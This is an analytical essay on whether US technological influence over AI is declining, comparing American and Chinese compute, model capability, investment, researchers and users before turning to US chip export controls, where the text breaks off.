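# Whether US technological influence is declining, and which governments will shape advanced AI

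## What technological influence means and how it becomes power over rules

Technological influence is a state's ability to affect what others build, use or permit through the technology it makes or controls. The United States has long had a great deal of it. American companies make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. But Chinese models are close behind and spreading abroad, and Washington has left or opposed several international efforts to govern AI. Whether American influence is declining depends partly on what counts as influence, and also on how far strength in a technology lets a government shape the rules that others follow.

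### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers by training the program on text, images and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

Many developers keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own servers and sell access over the internet. They can refuse a customer, and a government with authority over them can order them to do so. An open-weight model leaves much less room for this, because anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Open weights can win users quickly, but the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

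Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the compute of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Because chips are physical goods, customs officers can find and stop them at a border much more easily than a file of model weights. This makes chips a natural target for export controls, which require a government licence before a listed item, software or technology may reach foreigners.

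### Four meanings of influence

People who say a country leads in AI may mean that it makes the best technology, that people elsewhere use its technology, that it controls something others cannot replace, or that it sets the rules. Governments would like all four but often lack some of them. A company may build the strongest model and sell it to nobody abroad. The developer of a popular open-weight model may have users in dozens of countries but very little control over them. The Netherlands is not a leading maker of AI models, yet the Dutch company ASML has long been the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The European Union writes detailed rules for general-purpose models that come mostly from American and Chinese companies.

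The four can also conflict. A government that restricts exports to keep control of a technology gives up some foreign users, who may go to a competitor.

### Relative and absolute decline

A country is in absolute decline when it can do less than it could before. It is in relative decline when its share or its lead over others shrinks, which can happen even while its own capability grows. Suppose a country makes 40 of the world's 100 units of a good, and later makes 60 of 200. Its output has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent. Most arguments about American decline concern relative decline.

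Measures of decline are sensitive to the starting date. The American political scientist Joseph Nye put the US share of world product at more than a third after the Second World War and a little more than a fifth in the 1980s. In *Soft Power*, he attributed the fall to the war, which had strengthened the United States and damaged the other great powers, so the American share shrank as they recovered. Likewise, a comparison in AI that begins when a handful of American laboratories had the field nearly to themselves will almost certainly show a decline.

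The wider argument about American decline is decades old. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy tied a great power's standing to its relative economic strength and warned that the United States risked "imperial overstretch", a gap between its obligations and its resources. Nye answered in *Bound to Lead* (1990), and the two men debated in The New York Review of Books that October. Nye wrote that the American share of world product had held at about 23 per cent for a decade and a half, and that the country lacked "the will, not the wallet". Kennedy replied that better priorities could reduce the danger he had described, and that overstretch could come from failing to stay competitive as well as from military excess. The 1990s seemed to favour Nye, as the Soviet Union collapsed, Japan's bubble burst and the American economy grew strongly. Kennedy granted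 in the New Statesman (2023) that his book might have missed its moment had it come out three years later, but he stood by the link between economic capacity and power. *For over 30 years, Paul Kennedy's The Rise and Fall* (Cox, 2023) traces how the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, the 2008 crash and the growth of China revived the thesis.

Two distinctions from that dispute are relevant to AI. In his remark about will and wallet, Nye distinguished what a country can do from what its government chooses to do. Bruce Russett, another participant whose work Cox recalls, distinguished a state's power base from its control over outcomes, and thought that people who announced American decline rarely made this distinction.

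### Ding's theory of diffusion

Political scientists usually explain how new technology increases a country's relative economic strength by looking at leading sectors. In this account, a country rises by dominating invention in a few fast-growing industries, such as chemicals in the late nineteenth century. In *Research*, a summary of his publications, Jeffrey Ding argues for a different mechanism, which he developed in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. It centers on general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses across most of the economy and work together with other inventions. Steam, electricity and the computer are the standard examples.

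Such a technology raises national productivity only after firms in many industries have adopted it and changed how they work, which takes decades. According to Ding, the speed of this spread through the economy, called diffusion, depends on how many ordinary engineers can adapt the technology to a particular factory or office. He therefore gives most weight to what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, courses and technical associations that increase the number of such engineers. A country with fewer brilliant inventors but more competent engineers may well come out ahead.

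His evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. Britain spread mechanisation across many trades, helped by evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. Germany had the celebrated chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and gained more in productivity. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further and faster through the American economy. The political scientist David Kang doubts the Japanese case in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. Kang objects that Japan had too few people ever to match the United States, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per head to match it. Ding replies that Japan's economy did reach 71 per cent of the American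 one, while China's is at around 65 per cent.

Ding expects the United States to do better than China on AI. He told the Swiss bank UBS in a 2026 interview that China has excellent firms and universities at the frontier but is well behind in cloud computing and the basic digitisation of business records. He added that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions. He worries more about American limits on foreign students and reduced support for community colleges than about technology leaking to China.

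### The case against applying the theory to AI

Daniel Drezner, reviewing the book in the same roundtable, objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding partly agrees, but points to methods that score a technology by how many different classes of patent mention it, which would at least narrow the candidates. For AI, the harder objections concern what happens if it proves general-purpose but behaves unlike steam or electricity.

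Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in the roundtable whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. In Ding's mechanism, a scarce supply of human engineers limits how a technology spreads. If AI systems could do much of the adapting themselves, that constraint would loosen, and a country's advantage in training people would matter less.

Another objection is that an early lead in AI might grow instead of eroding. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines when this would happen. He models a leader and a follower, either of which may be a country or a bloc, in a world with artificial general intelligence, which he treats as AI that can do any economically valuable task a person can. The income gap between them is

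Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here Δy is the gap in output per head, α is capital's share of output, and the other terms are the gaps in capital per head (Δκ), in the quality of the technology (Δx) and in how widely each side has deployed AI (Δz). All the gaps are in logarithms. If α is one third and both sides have equal capital per head and equal deployment, a leader with technology twice as good produces about 1.6 times as much per head. The gap disappears if the follower deploys AI so widely that its effective labour per head is double the leader's. At any single moment, then, the equation is consistent with Ding's argument that wide use can make up for inferior technology.

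The disagreement comes from how the gaps change over time. Better AI may speed up the research that produces still better AI, and wide deployment may yield experience that improves the models and income that pays for more hardware. Imitation, the movement of knowledge between countries and slow investment work against these forces. Sytsma ran simulations over thousands of combinations of assumptions and found two patterns. In one, the follower catches up. In the other, even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance, and the follower's best chance is to act while the gap is still small. The model assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so it shows what could happen under those conditions and is not a forecast. It also complicates any simple contrast between inventing technology and spreading it, because wide deployment at home can make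 a lead permanent.

Sources also disagree about who is ahead in adoption. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes China as appearing to lead in spreading AI, and the United States as ahead in the self-improving systems that could widen its lead. This is nearly the opposite of Ding's view of China. The two are probably describing different things, since a country can put AI into many products while its smaller firms still keep records on paper.

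As Wei and Solingen point out, Ding's theory says little about dependence on foreign platforms and standards, which is its most important gap for the question of who sets rules. A country might spread AI through its whole economy using models and chips that another government can withhold. The theory is a reasonable guide to economic weight over several decades, but a much weaker guide to a dispute over chips or model access that a government wants to win within a year.

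### Five ways to shape rules

Nye's *The Future of American Soft Power* (Social Europe, 2025) defines power as the ability to get others to do what you want by coercion, payment or attraction. Governments have five main ways to turn this power into influence over AI rules.

The most direct way for a government to turn technological influence into power over rules is through legal authority over the companies. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why this authority can reach far beyond a country's borders. Global networks tend to grow around a few heavily connected hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can demand information about everyone who uses it. American agencies did this after the September 2001 attacks, when they used data from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international transfers, to trace groups that financed terrorism.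 A technological lead helps a state gain this authority because it tends to put the important companies under that state's law. Governments may still prefer not to use it. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states often have reasons to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them.

Control of supplies means withholding something that others need. In 2012, as Lawfare recounts, the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. American limits on chip sales to China work the same way. In June 2026, an American order used legal authority over Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Claude models. Technical superiority alone does not give a government this power. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could extract information from the companies at the centre of the internet but lacked the domestic institutions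 to cut other countries off from the internet. In finance, it could do both if its allies agreed. Such power lasts only until customers find a substitute, and each cut-off gives them a reason to look for one.

A government that controls access to a large market can influence foreign companies even though it has no authority over their home offices. A developer in California or Hangzhou that wants to sell a model in the European Union has to meet EU rules there, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. This influence depends on the number and wealth of the customers, so a government can have it without a strong AI company of its own.

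Expertise and example persuade other governments to copy a method or accept advice. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared basic nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, its main enemy. Making the most advanced systems helps, because the people who build and test them know things outsiders do not, but it is not enough. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology also required close cooperation and trust between scientists, and that the United States withheld such technology from China in the 1990s. Trust is easily lost, and Nye thought the United States was wasting it by withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization and by imposing tariffs on friendly countries. Walt (2026) makes a similar criticism in *The End of America's Soft Power*.

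A state needs hardly any technology to hold a veto in an international body. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, run by consensus, so any one member state can block a decision. This is mostly a power to prevent rules, because a state that wants a particular rule needs every other member to agree.

A lead in AI therefore adds most to a government's legal authority and control of supplies, and rather less to its expertise. It adds little to market access or a veto. A government can lead in the technology and still get few of the rules it wants, because the matter depends on markets or votes or because it chooses not to use the means it has.

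The same four questions apply to every attempt by a government to set terms for AI: what the government wanted, what means it used, what happened, and whether technological capability or a policy choice explains the result. The last question is the hardest to answer. If a different policy backed by the same technology would have changed the outcome, the policy choice explains much of the result. If the same policy would have failed without the technology, capability was necessary. Both can be true of one case, as when a government has a lead in chips and decides whom to sell them to.

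## How far the United States leads, by chips, models, money, researchers and users

US technological influence depends partly on how far ahead the country's technology is, which varies by measure. The United States has a large and growing lead in computing power and far more money. Its best models are probably seven or eight months ahead of China's. But fewer foreign researchers are moving there than before, and people now download Chinese open-weight models more often than American ones.

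### Computing power

The best recent estimate appears in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the American research organisation Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its researchers worked mainly from customs records and added production data for Chinese chips. According to 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory and wiring, so trade data can show where most of them go next.

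Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, gives the estimate by year. The United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Because every year's figure uses the same method, the rise is probably real, even if the records miss some of the chips that smugglers carried on to China.

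China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Rated speed can overstate a chip's performance in practice, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives this warning about Huawei's chips in particular.

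An older estimate gives similar shares but measures the performance of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips linked to work on one job. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the United States at about three-quarters of the world total and China at 15 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the dataset, which lists individual installations and can easily miss secretive ones. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

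The estimates of 75 per cent in May 2025 and 72 per cent in October 2026 do not show that the American share fell, because they measure different things. The first is a snapshot of known clusters, while the second adds up more than four years of chip deliveries. Only the yearly series shows a trend, and in it the American share is rising.

A chip can also sit in one country, belong to a company in another and be used from a third. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They build data centres in many countries and rent much of the capacity to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad, so the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to count all the compute they can reach, including domestic chips, legal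 imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report, IFP put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027. Capacity rented abroad would grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million. American-designed chips would provide about 65 per cent of the 2027 total.

On these figures China's compute nearly doubles in a year, but its share of the world total may still fall because the total is growing faster. In computing power, then, relative decline describes China better than the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the world stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and found that it had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*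 (You, October 2026) found that the compute sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

### Two figures for the gap between models

Two correctly calculated estimates give different impressions of the US lead over China in AI models. In March 2026, Stanford HAI put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and concluded that it had "effectively closed". At the start of May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

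The 2.7 per cent lead comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a version of the Elo system from chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the lower score.

Elo scores carry information only in their differences. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of the votes is

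P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d at 39, P is about 0.56, so voters should prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change that prediction, but it would shrink the percentage gap between the scores to 1.6 per cent, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4 per cent. The percentage depends on where the scale's designers put zero, which is also why a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10.

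A 56 per cent share is a narrow lead, and it was even narrower in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1. But a narrow lead in votes does not mean the models can do nearly the same work. Voters often ask things that both models can handle, and they may not notice an error in a polished answer. Stanford HAI itself cites a warning by Singh and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that companies could test several variants of a model on Arena before publishing one, and that training on Arena-style data improved a model's standing there.

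CAISI (2026) tested something much closer to ability. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with an approach taken from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

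p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then set the scale so that an extra 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and an extra 400 points multiply them by about ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the Chinese model should succeed about 7 per cent of the time. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 times in 100, it should succeed about 88 times. The same difference in ability therefore looks small on easy tests and very large on hard ones, as CAISI's results illustrate:

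| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (moving programs between languages) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

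DeepSeek's own technical report placed the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The report included none of the last three tests in the table. PortBench is private and ARC-AGI-2 is partly private, so it is hard for a developer to train on them, deliberately or not. On CAISI's full set of tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The headline came from that comparison.

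The eight-month estimate is approximate. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which CAISI built itself and had not yet described in detail. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each, so those two tests probably account for about two-fifths of its score. The model did badly on both, and its hacking result was itself an estimate from a subset of the tasks. Its abilities were also uneven, which a single score doesn't show. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but clearly lost to it on hacking.

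CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, which is a reasonable worry, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the scores, and people with other interests have reached similar answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, cites an average lag of about seven months from Epoch AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months when it released the model, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, mentions a joint American and British assessment that found the newer Kimi K3 well behind American models in cyber capabilities.

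How much an eight-month lag matters depends on how fast models are improving. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

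Suppose that Chinese models follow the same curve eight months later. That lag is about 2.22 doublings, and 2 to the power of 2.22 is about 4.7, so their tasks would be about a fifth as long. When an American model could handle 27-hour tasks, a Chinese one would manage a little under six hours. If horizons doubled only every seven months, the Chinese model would manage nearly half the American length. The exact ratio deserves little trust, because it combines a lag from CAISI's broad set of tests in April with a pace from METR's software tasks in November. But the example does show why a 39-point gap on Arena and an eight-month lag can describe the same models.

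### Money

The ratio is most lopsided for private investment. Heffernan quotes Stanford's 2025 figures of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to one. Private investment leaves out much of what large companies spend from their own profits, and Chinese government guidance funds, which put public money into favoured industries, complicate the comparison further. SAN's news report *The US is winning the AI race but China might've found a shortcut* was therefore wrong to conclude from this ratio that China had built almost equally good models with 23 times less money.

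Capital spending is a better guide to what each side is building. Goldman Sachs projected that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That is roughly 7.5 to one, close to the ratio in compute. Heffernan also reports growth of more than 80 per cent a year for the Chinese companies and about 76 per cent for the American ones. At those rates the American companies keep about the same proportional lead, but the gap in dollars widens from about $380 billion in 2025 to $660 billion in 2026.

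In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms together earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The estimate covered consumer apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, licensing, and indirect income through cloud services and advertising. The gap exists partly because most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, and it is hard to charge for something anyone can download. Revenue helps a company pay for its next round of chips. Chinese laboratories have much less revenue and depend more on parent companies, investors and the state.

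### Researchers

The clearest sign of American decline is the drop in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. Stanford HAI reports that this number has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. For every 100 people who arrived in 2017, that implies about 55 in the year before last and 11 in the latest year, so about half of the fall happened in a single year. Delays in recording recent moves could explain part of this, but the United States is attracting new talent at its lowest rate in more than a decade.

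The United States still has more AI talent than any other country. A fall in arrivals takes years to change the total, so what happens to people already there matters more in the short run. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have less compute for trying out new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

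Her evidence is persuasive about people leaving, the claim she set out to test, but less so about people who never come. She also reports that researchers from China made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so the country has a lot to lose if foreign researchers stop arriving. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more of them now stay there to work. These findings make Ding's worry about American limits on foreign students look better founded.

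China already leads in the number of AI papers, in citations and in patents granted, according to Stanford HAI, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. American patents still have more impact, and American organisations produced more of the year's notable models. Papers are now a weaker guide to the frontier, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their best models. *AI innovation*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, identifies flat federal funding for AI research as a problem for the United States. That funding has stayed at around $3.3 billion a year for four years, although deep learning came out of federally funded university laboratories.

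### Users

Chinese companies have gained most among people who choose and run their own models. During 2025, Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in both monthly and total downloads on Hugging Face, the most popular website for sharing them. The Atlantic Council reports, based on OpenRouter data, that Chinese open models grew from 1.2 per cent to 30 per cent of "global AI use" over the year.

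That second figure covers only requests that pass through OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account. It excludes use of the ChatGPT app and access that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers who use a switching service are probably more sensitive to price than most, and Chinese models are often cheap. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, the Chinese model cost less on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent below the American model's to 41 per cent above it.

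Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. One person may download a model many times or never run it, and a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. The Hugging Face ranking also leaves out nearly all the strongest American models, because their developers keep the weights private. It measures who leads among models that anyone can download, which is still a useful kind of influence.

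The United States leads, however, in finished products. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users, according to 80,000 Hours. A product's weekly count is lower than its monthly count, so ChatGPT's lead in monthly users is even larger. Revenue estimates also suggest that people are far more willing to pay for American models.

Across the four meanings of influence, the United States makes the best models and has the most paying customers, while Chinese developers supply a growing share of the models that other people build on. However, the best open-weight models have fallen further behind the best closed ones, which works against the Chinese side. The gap on Arena was seven points in August 2024, and Stanford HAI found that it had grown to 49 points by March 2026.

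### Europe, Britain, the Gulf and East Asia

No other country comes close to the United States or China in compute or models, but several supply things that neither can easily replace. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 positions. It counts separately the positions a country holds through companies headquartered there and those it holds because the work happens on its territory. Switzerland holds nine positions through its companies and one through its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through its territory. Neither kind of position gives a government control by itself.

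Taiwan has the strongest position of the group. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. AI-enabling goods make up 65 per cent of Taiwan's exports, according to the trade magazine Supply & Demand Chain Executive. Taiwan's chipmaking gives it leverage over both China and the United States, but probably more over China. Epoch AI traced chips through the trade between industries and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

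South Korea is a distant third in producing models. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. The count is rough, because it comes from a list that Epoch AI's staff curate by hand and credits a country if even one author works at an institution there. South Korean companies also make much of the fast memory that AI chips need and that Chinese chipmakers struggle to obtain. In 2025, Epoch AI listed a planned 3-gigawatt cluster in the south-west of the country, with a target date of 2028.

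Japan's position has declined the most. It was once a leader in scientific supercomputers, but by May 2025 it had only a marginal share of the world's AI clusters, as did Germany and France. Governments and universities used to build the largest machines, but now technology companies do, most of them American. Japan now matters to AI mainly because its companies sell materials and equipment to chip factories.

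The Gulf states are using their money and energy to gain a place in advanced AI. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's 2025 list is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and run with several American companies. A very rough estimate based on its power supply gives it the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030, more than the world total Stanford reported in 2026. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain plans up to 500 megawatts of capacity with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. Plans of this size are often delayed, and Epoch warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. If the Gulf campuses are built, they will move computing power out of the United States, but American companies will remain closely involved and American export law will still affect it.

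Europe has customers and a few important suppliers but develops few frontier models. Stanford HAI's AI Index credited it with two notable models in 2025, one French and one British. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the Index credits its work to Google when it counts by organisation, which may explain the low British figure. France has the biggest plans, including a 1-gigawatt campus with funding from the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, thanks largely to ASML, accounts for 7 per cent of world exports of AI equipment.

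### Whether the lead is shrinking

Measured from 2023, there is a good case that the American lead is shrinking. The United States then had a substantial lead on Arena, and within two years a Chinese model was within five points of the top. Chinese companies did this with a small fraction of the compute American companies had. They have since won the market for open-weight models, their spending is growing at least as fast as American companies' spending, and fewer researchers are moving to the United States. Chinese companies also have more room to expand their power supply, since China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States, according to SAN.

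The Cipher Brief adds that a lead of a few months may hardly matter to armed forces, which take years to absorb new technology. On this view, once a country's models are good enough, how quickly it puts them to use matters more than how far ahead they are. The same reasoning could apply to a ministry or a factory. This argument fits Ding's emphasis on diffusion, although he expects diffusion to favour the United States.

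The other side points out that most of the catching up happened before February 2025. Since then the gap on Arena has ranged from almost nothing to a few per cent, and the two countries have traded first place several times. But on broader sets of tests Chinese models have trailed by roughly seven or eight months, and the American share of new compute has risen sharply. Qian argues that people who expect China to overtake the United States keep mistaking resources for capabilities. Extra electricity can run inefficient chips, but it does not supply the advanced chips and memory that Chinese laboratories lack. Raw data from Chinese apps are also of limited use, because companies guard them from each other and recent gains have come more from specialised training after a model has learned from general text.

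Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. Chinese laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and can buy training materials cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price for them. According to an IFP analysis reported by ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, a comparison of companies rather than countries. Judging by how models have improved with compute in the past, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

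IFP's estimate rests on scarce evidence, and efficient engineering at companies such as DeepSeek could explain more of the missing months than IFP assumes. If the estimate is roughly right, the lead could grow when American companies protect their models better. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are copying outputs in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data such customers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects them to find ways round the safeguards. Customers can also still see the actions a model takes while writing software.

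The lag between public releases may also understate the US lead. American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lag. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but less is known about them.

The strongest reason to expect the gap to widen is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check much of this. A laboratory with better models and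 more chips should gain more from such help, and this kind of feedback makes a lead compound in Sytsma's simulations. It is less clear how much of the benefit stays in the United States, since each stronger model an American company releases also gives Chinese laboratories a better one to learn from.

When progress speeds up, the lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows. Suppose the lag fell from eight months to five while the doubling time for the length of tasks models can handle fell from seven months to 3.6. China would be fewer months behind, but the tasks American models can handle would go from 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as those Chinese models can handle. The evidence since early 2025 is consistent with a steady lag and a growing gap in ability. That is a problem for anyone in Beijing who wants a model as good as the American one this year, but it matters less to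 a government elsewhere that wants a cheap model it can run itself.

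## American limits on chip sales to China

Part of the American lead in compute comes from export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has banned or required licenses for sales to China of advanced AI chips and many of the machines and parts that Chinese companies need to make their own. The United States has restricted supplies more fully here than anywhere else in AI, so these controls are a good test of what such restrictions can achieve.

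### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data and feeds it to the logic die. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking memory dies, and they place the stacks right beside the logic die so that thousands of very short wires can join the two. A fast logic die with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

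American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips. TSMC makes the logic dies in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. South Korea supplies most of the memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by CNews.

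Washington has direct authority over chip designs and some of the factory equipment, but most of the production happens under other governments. The foreign direct product rule extends American control to some of that production by requiring an American licence for certain foreign-made goods if American technology or equipment helped to produce them. The rule keeps TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. The Commerce Department extended it to more foreign-made goods in December 2024, according to *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington.

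The controls still depend on allies, because Chinese factories could buy from Dutch and Japanese toolmakers if Washington stopped only American ones. American officials added more chipmaking equipment to the controls in October 2023, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Epoch AI notes that the controls cover the American company Lam Research's machines for etching vertical channels through silicon, but not those of its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron. They also don't cover most of the machines that bond one die on top of another. China accounted for about 27 per cent of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter.

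### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules in October 2022. They barred sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. BIS said the rules were meant to limit China's military modernisation. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes a broader goal of maximising the American advantage by making it hard for China to train and run AI models at scale. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed under the limits, including the H800 and later the H20.

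BIS spent the next two years closing gaps in its export controls. In October 2023, it stopped testing the speed of connections between chips and began testing a chip's computing power relative to its area. It also extended the licensing rules to 43 countries. In December 2024, it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its aims by then included holding back China's own chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the months before the HBM rule took effect.

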